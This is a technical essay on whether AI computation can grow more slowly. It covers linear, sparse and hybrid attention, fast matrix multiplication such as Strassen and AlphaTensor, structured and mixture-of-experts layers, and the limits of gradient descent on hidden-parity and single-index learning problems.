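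Duman Keles and colleagues describe a series of approximations to softmax attention, of which linear attention is the simplest. Replacing the exponential with a polynomial makes the number of steps proportional to the number of tokens, but each extra power multiplies the steps per token by the head's width. With a width of 128, a second-order polynomial takes fewer steps than standard attention only above about 16,000 tokens, and a third-order one only above about 2 million (arithmetic, ignoring constants). To pick out one token among a million, the polynomial has to approximate the exponential of 13.8, and the Taylor series up to the 14th power is still about 40% too low. Linear attention therefore approximates softmax attention poorly where a single token matters, and a model that uses it has to learn to work differently.

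### The limit of a fixed memory

The main problem with a fixed-size state is recall. A table 128 numbers wide has room for 128 keys that don't interfere with one another. With more keys than that, reading one value also brings back pieces of others. The KV cache avoids this by storing each token's key and value separately, so it grows with every token.

Storage capacity alone may not be the tightest limit. Suppose a model has 48 layers with 32 heads each, and every head has a state of 128 by 128 numbers at 16 bits. Together the states hold about 50 megabytes, while a million tokens of text take about 2 megabytes. A more practical difficulty is that a linear layer has to select what to keep before the question arrives, while a standard transformer can go back to any earlier token afterwards.

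State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also carry a fixed-size state through the text. At each token they scale down the old state and add new information. In Mamba the amount of scaling depends on the token, so the model can learn to keep a name and drop a filler word. Alman and Yu's bound applies to these models too, because their running time grows almost in proportion to n.

Newer forms of linear attention manage their memory better. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-weight model, describes one called Kimi Delta Attention. For each new token, the layer looks up the value already stored under that token's key, compares it with the new value and writes only the difference. If a text gives a meeting time as three o'clock and later corrects it to four, this update, called the delta rule, can replace the old time with the new one, whereas simple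 addition leaves a mixture of the two.

The layer also lets old information decay. An earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, uses one decay rate for each head, while Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate rate for each row of the state. In the AliceAI team's experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion weights, switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. Both designs have the same growth rate, so the improvement came purely from the model using its memory better.

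Updating a state one token at a time would be inefficient on a GPU, because each step has to wait for the one before. According to *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), Kimi's version processes tokens in chunks to do more of the work in parallel.

### DeepSeek's sparse attention

Sparse attention keeps a record of earlier tokens but reads only the parts that look relevant. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds, which alternate across the model's layers.

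In the first, the model merges the keys and values of every m neighbouring tokens into one compressed entry, using learned weights. A small component called the indexer then scores each compressed entry for the current token, using 4-bit numbers to reduce computation. The model keeps only the highest-scoring entries and runs ordinary attention on them. It also attends to a window of recent uncompressed tokens, because nearby words tend to matter most and a token can't otherwise attend to the rest of its own block.

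The second kind compresses much more heavily and then reads every compressed entry. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, has 41 layers that can look back over the whole context. Of these, 21 select the top 512 entries and 20 read a record compressed 128 to 1. With a million tokens of context, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 entries for each new token (1,000,000 ÷ 128).

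DeepSeek estimates that with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token and 10% of the KV cache of its predecessor, V3.2. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%, though some of its FLOP reduction comes from being a smaller model. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the improvement over full attention should be larger. The FLOP figures are calculated amounts of arithmetic, not measured running times.

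DeepSeek has given the n² term a much smaller constant factor, but the growth rate is still n². The indexer scores every earlier block for every new token, so ten times as much context means ten times as many scores per token. The heavily compressed layers also read ten times as many entries per token. Only the attention to the selected entries stops growing with context length.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* also tries to narrow the search. The model specifies which positions in the context to use, and the indexer scans only those. If the specified part grew more slowly than the whole context, this could change the growth rate during writing, but the model would still have to read the text once to select the positions.

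DeepSeek claims that V4-Pro in its highest reasoning mode beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with long contexts. This suggests that selecting a few hundred entries doesn't ruin recall, and that processing language rarely requires comparing all pairs of tokens. But DeepSeek also changed the connections between layers and the training method, so the result isn't a clean test of sparse attention.

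### Hybrids of linear and full attention

Other developers use linear attention in most layers and full attention in the rest. The linear layers keep a running summary using little compute, and the few full layers can still find an exact detail anywhere in the text. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) recommends between three and six linear layers for each full one to match a transformer's recall.

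The most careful published comparison is *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The team trained a model that has 48 billion weights, uses 3 billion of them for each token, and has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of full attention. They also trained a full-attention model with the same recipe, and a third model with Gated DeltaNet in its linear layers. The scores below, after training on 1.4 trillion tokens, come from a Chinese translation of the report (*Kimi Linear*, 2026).

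| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning, 4,000 tokens) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| RULER (recall and tracking, 128,000 tokens) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |

On the short test, Kimi Linear ran at about the same speed as full attention, as expected from the ceiling. On the long test, it was 3.98 times as fast, according to Moonshot AI's model card. At a million tokens, it took less than a sixth as long to generate each token. Its KV cache is also up to 75% smaller, as expected from removing the cache in three out of four layers.

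The speed-up of 6.3 at a million tokens is more than the factor of four expected from the layer ratio. The limit on arithmetic savings doesn't apply directly, because the speed of generating text often depends on how fast the chip can fetch the cache. A smaller cache probably also lets the server handle more users at once, so each weight it fetches serves more of them.

The quality result is more surprising because a model with less memory beat one that could look up everything. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid did slightly worse than full attention on the long test, so the design of the linear layer seems to matter a lot. The developer of the winning method built all three models, which were small by current standards. Later experiments by the AliceAI team give some outside support, but they compared two linear designs with each other, not with full attention.

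Moonshot AI has since used the method at a much larger scale. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights and a context of a million tokens, again with three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each full attention layer. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it 57.1 on its index, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9. A hybrid can therefore come close to the best models, although the score doesn't measure how much the attention layers contributed. Moonshot AI reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but credits this to all its changes together, including new training data.

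Alibaba's Qwen3-Next combines Gated DeltaNet with full attention in the same ratio. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used linear attention in most layers of its M1 model but returned to full attention in every layer of M2 in 2025. Its engineers explained that their hybrids had matched full attention on common benchmarks but were weaker at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. K3 is some evidence that better linear layers can overcome much of this weakness, but MiniMax's experience is a good reason to distrust results from small models and short tests.

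The table compares how these designs grow. The window of 4,096 tokens is an invented example.

| Design | What a layer reads for each new token, with a million tokens of context | Growth of total computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | 1 million keys and values | n² |
| Window of 4,096 tokens | 4,096 keys and values | n |
| Linear attention or Mamba | One state of fixed size | n |
| Three linear layers to one full | A fixed state in three layers, 1 million keys and values in the fourth | n² |
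| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selecting layers | 512 entries, after scoring every compressed block | n² |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, heavily compressed layers | About 7,800 entries | n² |

The hybrids' computation still grows quadratically with context length because a quarter of their layers compare every pair of tokens. In the example with a width of 8,192, eliminating the attention computation in three layers out of four would speed up the arithmetic about 3.5 times at a million tokens, compared with 21 times if it were eliminated in all four (calculated). Even at longer contexts, the speedup from changing three layers out of four could never exceed four times. Developers could already get the better growth rate by using only linear layers, but they keep some full-attention layers because, as *KV Cache Optimization Strategies* says of Kimi Linear, the model needs them "to maintain global information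 flow".

A claim that a frontier model has no quadratic step should therefore count as unproven until outsiders have tested it. They would need to time the model on inputs of several lengths, to check that its running time grows more slowly than quadratically, and compare it with a full-attention model trained on the same data. The tests should include facts hidden at unpredictable places and questions that link several of them, because a fixed-size memory is most likely to fail on these.

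## Whether the weight matrices could be made cheaper

However little computation attention takes, a transformer still has to multiply every token's list of numbers by the model's weight matrices. In the 145-billion-weight model described earlier, these multiplications make up 90% of a layer's computation at a context of 8,192 tokens. Engineers could multiply the same matrices in fewer steps, or change the model so that each token needs fewer multiplications. Changing the model has saved much more computation so far.

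### Strassen's seven multiplications

The schoolbook method multiplies two n × n matrices with n³ multiplications. A program can also cut each matrix into quarters and treat the quarters as single numbers. If the first matrix has quarters a and b on top and c and d below, and the second has e and f on top and g and h below, the top right quarter of the answer is af + bh. Each of the four quarters of the answer needs two products, so there are eight in total.

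In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications. His method multiplies sums and differences of quarters and uses some of the products more than once. For example, it calculates a(f − h) and (a + b)h. Adding these gives af − ah + ah + bh, which is af + bh. The method also uses (a + b)h to calculate the top left quarter, and this kind of reuse saves a multiplication.

Using seven products instead of eight saves only 12.5%, but the program can apply the same method within each of the seven. It can repeat this at more levels in a larger matrix, so the number of steps grows as n^2.81 instead of n³. The table shows the saving for n = 16,384, which is comparable to the size of a large model's weight matrices (arithmetic).

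| How far the program applies Strassen's method | Saving in multiplications | Saving with additions counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One level | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Three levels | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Down to blocks of 8 × 8 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Down to single numbers | 6.5 | 1.9 |

The last row is worse than the one above it if we count additions, because each level adds or subtracts blocks 18 times. Adding large blocks takes little time compared with multiplying them, but for single numbers an addition is as much work as a multiplication. None of these savings is close to the commenter's factor of 100.

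### The record exponent

Theorists have since found algorithms with much slower growth. The exponent can't be lower than 2, since the answer has n² entries. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) proves the best upper bound so far, 2.371177, down from 2.371339. About 40% of the improvement came from using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, to refine the team's optimisation method. If the constant factors were equal, the new exponent would save 0.16% of the operations at n = 16,384 (calculated from the two exponents).

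At this size, an algorithm with the record exponent and the same constant factor as the schoolbook method would be about 450 times faster (arithmetic), which would easily pass the commenter's test. But the real constant factor is too large for practical use. *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, Duan and colleagues, 2024) explains the approach behind all the records of the past four decades. The approach starts with a small calculation that is known to take little computation, combines a huge number of copies of it, and then deletes parts until only separate matrix multiplications remain. The low exponent appears only as the number of copies grows without limit, so the method mainly proves what is possible for enormous matrices.

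The approach also has proven limits. It can't take the exponent below 2.3078 from its usual starting point, and even much more general versions can't reach 2. A practical breakthrough would probably need a different kind of algorithm. No proof rules one out, because the only known lower bound on the exponent is 2.

### Records for small matrices

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for new methods of Strassen's kind by playing a game that penalized each multiplication. Its best-known method multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, whereas two levels of Strassen's method take 49. But it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so it is useless for neural networks. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed in some rectangular cases, such as a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 5 one.

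AlphaEvolve found a 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices in 2025, but it used complex numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) soon removed that requirement. For n = 16,384, applying the new method recursively down to single numbers takes 13% fewer multiplications than Strassen's (arithmetic). However, the version in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) also needs 204 additions, subtractions and scalings at each step. When these are included, the schoolbook method needs 2.0 times as many operations as this version and 1.9 times as many as Strassen's.

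Rounding is a further difficulty. Suppose a chip stores only three significant digits and a program subtracts 1,000 from 1,003. The chip rounds 1,003 to 1,000, so the answer is 0 instead of 3. Strassen's method and its relatives create many differences of this kind. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) reduces the error of the 48-multiplication method, but its version needs 284 additions and other simple operations per step, which brings the saving down to 1.5 (arithmetic). Language models already use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, so they can tolerate little further loss of accuracy.

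### What GPUs gain from it

Strassen's method needs fewer operations than the standard one for any matrix with at least 16 rows. Yet *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) lists earlier programs for ordinary processors and GPUs that became faster than the standard method only at sizes somewhere between 896 and 20,000 rows. Reading and writing the extra sums of blocks slowed them down. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) mentions a GPU program that used up to four levels of Strassen's method, but in the 64-bit arithmetic common in scientific computing. In AlphaTensor's tests on an NVIDIA V100, with matrices of about 8,000 rows, Strassen's method was roughly 4% faster than the standard one. A method that AlphaTensor had selected for its measured speed gained about another 4%.

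Zhu, Cao and colleagues report the best recent figures in *FalconGEMM* (2026). Their software chooses among many methods of this kind, or uses standard multiplication when none would help. It also combines the seven products on the chip without first writing them to main memory. They tested 960 matrix shapes based on three existing models. On an NVIDIA H20, the software was on average 7.5% faster than NVIDIA's library with 16-bit numbers, and on an A100 it was 11.8% faster with 32-bit numbers. The time that whole models took to process their input improved by 11% to 18%. AlphaTensor's own software often ran slower than standard multiplication on the smaller shapes.

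These GPUs suit the method unusually well. The H20 has about the same memory speed as other data-centre chips of its generation but only about a seventh of the H100's matrix speed, so it benefits from doing less arithmetic even if that means moving more data. By Zhu and colleagues' formula, one level of Strassen's method breaks even at about 1,900 rows on the H20 and about 10,800 on the Rubin GPU, where the gain at 16,384 rows is only 4% (arithmetic). Preparing the weights in advance would roughly double that gain, but training changes the weights at every step.

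A 7.5% speed-up would still save about $70 million of every $1 billion spent on matrix multiplication. Zhu and colleagues report about 17% less error than AlphaTensor's software, but that figure doesn't show how much less accurate the result is than one from standard multiplication.

### Matrices with a built-in pattern

The other approach changes the calculation by using structured weight matrices. A structured matrix follows a pattern that lets a program multiply by it quickly, and training adjusts only the numbers within that pattern.

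A butterfly matrix uses the pattern of the fast Fourier transform. For a width of 4,096, it mixes the numbers in pairs in each of 12 rounds. A Monarch matrix needs only two rounds. In its sparsest common form, it arranges the 4,096 numbers in a 64 × 64 grid and mixes them within each row, then within each column. After both rounds, every input can affect every output. A Monarch matrix can also mix the numbers in fewer, larger groups.

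| Kind of matrix, width 4,096 | Multiplications per token | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 16.8 million | 1 |
| Monarch, 4 blocks | 8.4 million | 2 |
| Monarch, 64 blocks | 524,000 | 32 |
| Butterfly | 98,000 | 171 |

*Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (2025) shows that the two kinds are opposite ends of one family, in which fewer rounds mean larger blocks. GPUs process large blocks more efficiently. *Monarch* (2022) reports up to twice the speed of dense multiplication.

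A faster layer is useful only if the model still learns as well, so Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2024), in *Compute Better Spent*, measured how error fell as computation increased. They used the saved computation to make the layers wider, since a structured layer can be about ten times wider than a dense layer of width 1,024 for the same computation. They also had to change the learning rates, because structured layers often did worse than dense ones at the usual settings, which could easily have led a researcher to dismiss a good design.

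On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the exponent of the scaling law for training error depended on the kind of matrix. The team's own block tensor-train, which generalises the Monarch matrix, had the best exponent. Its advantage over dense matrices grew with computation, as the commenter's claim would predict. The Monarch matrix with four blocks did at least as well as dense matrices at every amount of computation, but it didn't improve the exponent. On ImageNet, a larger image collection, networks with block tensor-train matrices matched a dense network while using up to 3.8 times less computation.

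Language models gained much less. A small GPT-2 with structured matrices outperformed the dense version with the same amount of computation, but nearly all of its advantage came from the final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. That step takes a negligible share of a large model's computation.

In *Searching for Efficient Linear Layers over a Continuous Space of Structured Matrices*, Potapczynski, Qiu and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test, comparing models at the best split between model size and amount of training data for each compute budget. They cut the vocabulary to 96 symbols so that the final step would not distort the result, and they searched a continuous range of patterns that included most earlier proposals. The best patterns had almost the same scaling laws as dense matrices. Patterns did worse if they used the same weight several times in one multiplication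 or passed the information through a narrow middle. The models had at most 76 million weights, so a difference could still appear at larger sizes.

Potapczynski and colleagues explain that the results on images looked so much better because networks trained on ordinary image collections go through the same pictures many times, so data limits them more than computation does. A language model is trained mostly on new text and seems to benefit from every additional weight. A dense multiplication takes d² steps and uses d² weights. A structured matrix takes fewer steps but also has fewer weights, and the model has to be wider to make up for them. The number of steps per matrix therefore grows more slowly with d, but the computation needed to reach a given error hardly changes.

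*Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (2026) fits this account fairly well. It studies low-rank matrices, which reduce each token's list to a shorter one and then expand it again. With changes to keep training stable, models using these matrices performed as well as dense ones for the same training computation, but no better. Potapczynski and colleagues had found worse results for low-rank matrices. The practical benefit comes after training, because the best low-rank model for a given amount of training computation is smaller than the best dense one and so takes less computation to run.

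### Mixture-of-experts

If the number of weights matters so much, a better design would add weights but use only some of them for each token, which is called conditional computation. The most common form is the mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

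A mixture-of-experts model should be compared with a dense model of equal quality. One that uses 5% of its weights does 20 times less computation than a dense model with the same total number of weights, but that dense model would probably be better.

| Model | Share used per token | Saving over an equally good dense model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeekMoE, 16 billion weights | 18% of weights | about 2.5 |
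| Small GPT-2, standard experts | 2 of 16 experts | 4.1 |
| Small GPT-2, structured experts in every weight matrix | 2 of 16 experts | 5.3 |
| Ling-mini-beta, 17.5 billion weights | 5% of weights | over 7 |

The two GPT-2 results come from Potapczynski and colleagues, who combined experts with their structured matrices. The other two come from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025). All four are far below the factor of 25 to 50 that Trask attributes to models of this kind.

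Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models to find out what determines the saving. The saving rose steadily as the share of experts in use fell, and it also rose with the training budget, following a power law. The second result is the best evidence in this area for a changed growth rate, because a better constant factor would give the same saving at every budget.

They checked their formula by training Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion weights on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta used 850 million weights per token and ended with a slightly lower error. This confirms the size of the saving at one budget, about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP (arithmetic), but not that the saving keeps growing at budgets like that of Grok 4, whose training run was about 100,000 times larger.

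The saving also has drawbacks that a FLOP count leaves out. Ling-mini-beta has to keep almost three times as many weights in memory as the dense model it matched. Mixture-of-experts models also do best with more training data than dense models do. For a budget of 10²² FLOP, Tian and colleagues' formulas give an optimum of about 320 billion training tokens, compared with 180 billion for a dense model (arithmetic).

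### How few weights a token can use

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found that, counting only FLOP, developers should keep adding experts so that each token uses a smaller share of the weights. In their fitted scaling law, error kept falling down to the sparsest models in the range they studied, which used 1.5% of their weights per token.

The answer changed when they instead fixed the hardware and time, at four servers with NVIDIA B200 chips running for five days. With many small experts, the chips spend more of their time sending tokens to one another and starting small calculations, so models that used less than 4% of their weights could no longer finish the planned 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in time. If each server has eight chips running 16-bit arithmetic, utilisation had fallen below about 11% (arithmetic). The best model for this cluster was less sparse.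 Its predicted error was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest model, which corresponds to giving the correct next token about 3% more probability on average (arithmetic).

Sarkar and colleagues then trained models with up to 250 billion weights. As they had predicted, the models' ranking by hardware time was the reverse of their ranking by FLOP. With faster connections between chips, the best model would be sparser. But if the growing advantage of mixture-of-experts depends on using an ever smaller share of the weights, falling hardware utilisation will cancel part of each gain.

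Smaller experts are also poor candidates for Strassen's method, which needs large matrices. Zhu and colleagues' software found a faster method for 98% of the weight-matrix multiplications in a video model on the H20, but for only 58% in DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model. Engineers therefore can't simply multiply the savings from smaller experts by those from Strassen's method.

### Trees of single neurons

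A fast feedforward network takes conditional computation much further by arranging its neurons as a tree. Each neuron's output determines whether the token goes left or right, so a token uses only the neurons along one path. A tree of 32,767 neurons has 15 levels, so each token uses 15 neurons and needs about 2,200 times fewer operations than if it used them all. Doubling the number of neurons adds only one to each token's path, so the operations per token grow as log n instead of n, where n is the number of neurons.

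The speed-up for a whole model would be much smaller. The feed-forward network accounts for two-thirds of the work in a standard transformer's weight matrices, so eliminating that work would make the matrices three times faster overall. A tree also has to fetch different weights for each token. If each neuron's weights lie together in memory, the tree needs a 210-fold saving to break even on a Rubin GPU, as calculated earlier. The feed-forward part would then be about 10 times faster, and all the weight matrices together about 2.5 times faster (arithmetic).

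A bigger worry is that quality may suffer, because a token that passes through 15 neurons gets far less processing than one that passes through thousands, and two tokens that need the same knowledge may end up on different branches. Training is also awkward, because a strict choice between left and right gives gradient descent, the usual training method, no slope to follow. The simplest solution is to calculate every branch during training and blend the results, but then the saving applies only after training.

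### Very many experts and lookup memories

A less extreme design keeps the router but uses a very large number of tiny experts. The router then becomes the bottleneck. In a model of width 8,192, scoring a million experts one by one would take 8.2 billion multiplications per token, about ten times as many as the rest of the layer.

A method called product keys avoids most of this work. It identifies each expert by a code with two halves, each with 1,000 possible values. The router scores all 2,000 half-codes, then searches for the best expert only among combinations of the highest-scoring halves. This takes about 8.2 million multiplications, a thousand times fewer, and the number grows only as the square root of the number of experts.

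Such small experts may not be useful. Tian and colleagues found that making experts smaller helped only up to a point. At this width, their best experts had roughly 1,400 to 2,000 neurons each. They used a standard method of spreading tokens evenly among the experts, and a different method might favour smaller experts, but a single neuron is far smaller than the best size they found.

In a lookup memory, each expert is a stored list of numbers, and the model adds up the few lists that best match the token. Suppose a layer of width 8,192 has a memory of a million lists and reads 32 of them per token. The memory would hold ten times as many weights as the rest of the layer, but reading the lists on a Rubin GPU would add about 7% to the layer's running time. This figure is calculated by assuming that the reads and the rest of the layer both run at full speed.

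Storage would limit this sooner than arithmetic would. One such memory takes about 16 gigabytes, so giving one to each of 80 layers would take 1.3 terabytes. A developer would have to spread them over several chips, and fetching a list from another chip is much slower. Several layers could share a memory instead.

This comes closest to Trask's library with a good catalogue, since doubling the number of lists increases the amount of searching by only about 40% and leaves the amount of reading unchanged. But stored lists are best suited to supplying facts. If a model's remaining errors come mostly from poor reasoning, a larger memory could make its weights take very little computation to use without making the model much better.

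## Whether gradient descent needs more work and data than learning requires

The savings described so far would reduce the work in each pass through a model, which training repeats for every token, often trillions of times. The backward pass calculates the gradient, which measures how the error responds to each weight, and gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a small batch of examples. SGD could do more work than necessary to compute each gradient, or take far more steps and examples than the problem requires.

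### The work in one gradient

Backpropagation computes the exact gradient with the work of a few runs of the model. The more obvious method, changing one weight at a time and rerunning the model to see how the error changes, would take 145 billion extra runs at every step for a model with 145 billion weights. Backpropagation starts from the error and goes backwards through the calculation, finding how strongly each intermediate result affected the error. It then reuses that number for all the weights that contributed to that result.

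*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, describes the cheap gradient principle, which says that computing a function's whole gradient takes at most a constant factor more work than computing the function. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), the constant is always below 6 and typically 2 to 3. Transformers fit this range, since training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token and running the model takes 2. Training would be only three times faster even if the backward pass took no work.

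### Sharing work between examples

A program normally calculates the gradient for each example separately and adds up the results. For a network with n units in one hidden layer and m examples, this takes about n × m evaluations of a unit. Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt (2017), in *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization*, showed that if SETH, the assumption behind the attention bounds, is true, no method can do substantially better than n × m on every input, for example by handling the whole batch at once in closer to n + m steps. The result covers common kinds of unit, including ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and it holds even for a very rough estimate of the gradient's size.

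Networks whose units square their inputs are an exception. A program can first combine all the units into one d × d table, where d is the length of each input, and then apply the table to every example. Linear attention uses the same rearrangement. With a million units, a million examples and inputs of 100 numbers, the work falls from about 10¹⁴ steps to 2 × 10¹⁰, a factor of 5,000 (arithmetic). As with attention, the large saving requires changing what the network calculates.

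Backurs and colleagues also proved near-quadratic lower bounds for training the top layer of a network while the lower layers stay fixed, and for three kernel methods, which learn by measuring the similarity of every pair of examples. One of these is the support vector machine, which looks for the best boundary between two groups. Their proof compares the answers for each group alone with the answer for both together. The combined answer is roughly the sum of the separate ones if and only if no example in one group lies close to any in the other. A fast solver could therefore detect close pairs quickly, which SETH rules out.

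These bounds have little effect on ordinary training. The kernel bounds apply only when the solution must be extremely accurate, and the top-layer bound applies at an error of about 1/(4n). A useful model seldom needs such accuracy, and SGD avoids the quadratic work by finding a less accurate solution. The gradient bound is more relevant, but it covers only the work in each step, not the number of steps or examples needed.

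### Finding a hidden parity

The clearest case in which gradient descent has the wrong growth rate is an artificial puzzle. Each example is a row of n random bits, labeled by whether the number of ones at k secret positions is odd or even, and the learner has to find those positions. With 100 bits and six secret positions, there are about 1.2 billion possible sets of positions. Each labeled example rules out roughly half of the remaining sets, so about 30 examples (log₂ of 1.2 billion) contain enough information to identify the right one.

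Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the secret positions quickly. Each example gives one equation, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. If a row has ones only at positions 3, 8 and 20 and its label is odd, then an odd number of those three positions are secret. Slightly more than 100 such equations usually determine the answer. The method adds equations together to remove one unknown at a time, which takes about n³ steps however many positions are secret.

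Gradient methods need a number of steps that grows roughly as n^k, like a search through all the candidate sets (arithmetic).

| Secret positions (k) | Candidate sets, 100 bits | Candidate sets, 1,000 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4,950 | 500,000 |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 41 billion |
| 6 | 1.2 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Elimination's steps, for any k | 1 million | 1 billion |

With six secret positions, there are 1,200 times as many candidates as elimination steps for 100 bits, and 1.4 million times as many for 1,000 bits. The ratio grows with the size of the problem, which is what the 2018 commenter meant by "the wrong complexity class". With only two secret positions, elimination would be slower.

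### Why averages reveal so little

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses the statistical-query model to explain the difficulty. In this model, a learner can't see individual examples. It can only query averages over the data, such as how often a guess agrees with the label, and each answer may be off by a small tolerance. A gradient is an average of this kind. If SGD estimates it from a batch of 10,000 examples, the random error is about 1 in 100.

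In the parity puzzle, a guess with five of the six positions right agrees with the label exactly half the time, and so does a guess with none right, so the learner can't tell when it is getting closer. Each question can separate at most about one divided by the square of the tolerance candidates from the rest. At a tolerance of 1 in 100, that is 10,000 candidates per question, so 1.2 billion candidates take about 120,000 questions. If each question uses a fresh batch of 10,000 examples, that works out to 1.2 billion examples in all. A larger batch reduces the number of questions but not the total number of examples.

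This bound does not apply to elimination, which combines individual examples exactly instead of averaging them. The bound also assumes that the gradients are inexact. Barak and colleagues mention a proof that SGD can solve parities efficiently if its gradients are accurate enough and the network has a very particular design, but ordinary training meets neither condition.

Experiments then tested how close real networks come to the limit. They used rows of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two to four secret positions, 15 main network designs, and a range of batch sizes, starting weights and error measures. For every combination, at least one learning rate let the network solve the puzzle within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. A simplified transformer also succeeded with batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly in line with the statistical-query bound, but more steeply on larger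 puzzles.

During most of a run, accuracy was no better than guessing, and then it rose suddenly. The weights on the secret positions had been growing all along, too slowly to affect the accuracy. A random search would sometimes succeed unusually early by luck, but no run did in a million trials. In a simple case with n bits and k secret positions, the gradient at a secret position differs from the others by an amount proportional to 1/n^((k−1)/2). For 100 bits and six secret positions, this is about 1 part in 100,000, and a constant factor makes it smaller still. Detecting it takes at least 10 billion examples (arithmetic). Gradient descent therefore does about as well as a method based on rough averages can, and a much faster learner would have to use the examples differently.

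### A few wrong labels

Elimination works only if the labels are correct. If each equation has a 10% chance of being wrong, the sum of two equations has an 18% chance of being wrong, and after many additions the result is almost as likely to be wrong as right. The learner could choose 100 examples, solve them as if every label were correct, check the answer, and try again with different examples if it fails. The table shows how much work this takes (arithmetic).

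| Bits | Wrong labels | Expected attempts | Total steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1% | 3 | 3 million |
| 100 | 10% | 38,000 | 38 billion |
| 1,000 | 1% | 23,000 | 2.3 × 10¹³ |

With 10% of labels wrong, elimination on 100 bits takes about 30 times as many steps as there are candidate sets. The number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of bits, so for any fixed share of wrong labels, elimination eventually loses its advantage. Gradient descent is affected much less, because 10% wrong labels weaken every correlation by only a fifth, and about 1.6 times as many examples can make up for that (arithmetic).

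Better methods for noisy parities exist, but their advantage is much smaller. The algorithm in *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) takes about n^(ωk/3) steps, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. This works out to about n^(0.79k) with the record exponent of 2.371, n^(0.94k) with Strassen's method, and n^k with schoolbook multiplication, so the gain disappears with the routines GPUs normally use. In 2024, *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* still treated n^(ωk/3) as the best known growth rate for high noise.

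Nobody has proved that noisy parities can't be learned much faster, but cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that they are hard, so many capable people have had a reason to look for a faster method. The noise-free puzzle is proof that gradient descent can have the wrong growth rate, but the known gap is much smaller for noisy parities, which are more like real data because they contain noise.

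### Reusing examples and transforming labels

There is more room to improve on SGD in an easier problem, the single-index model. Each example is a list of d random numbers, and its label depends only on one weighted sum of them, z. The learner has to find the d weights. Roughly d examples contain enough information to do this. The number that SGD needs depends on the information exponent, the lowest degree of any polynomial in z that correlates with the label. For example, the label z³ − 3z has no correlation with z or z², so its information exponent is 3.

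*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) explains why a high exponent makes learning slow. SGD that minimises squared error learns only from correlations with the label itself. If the label is z multiplied by random noise that averages zero, then the label averages zero for every value of z, and those correlations contain nothing useful. The square of the label does depend on z, so a learner that squares the labels first can find the weights.

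The table gives the approximate number of examples needed when each input is a list of 1,000 numbers and the label is a polynomial of odd degree, such as z³ − 3z. It ignores constants and logarithms (arithmetic).

| Method | Growth | Exponent 3 | Exponent 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD, each example used once | d^(p−1) | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| SGD with a smoothed error measure | d^(p/2) | 32,000 | 32 million |
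| Transforming the labels first | d | 1,000 | 1,000 |

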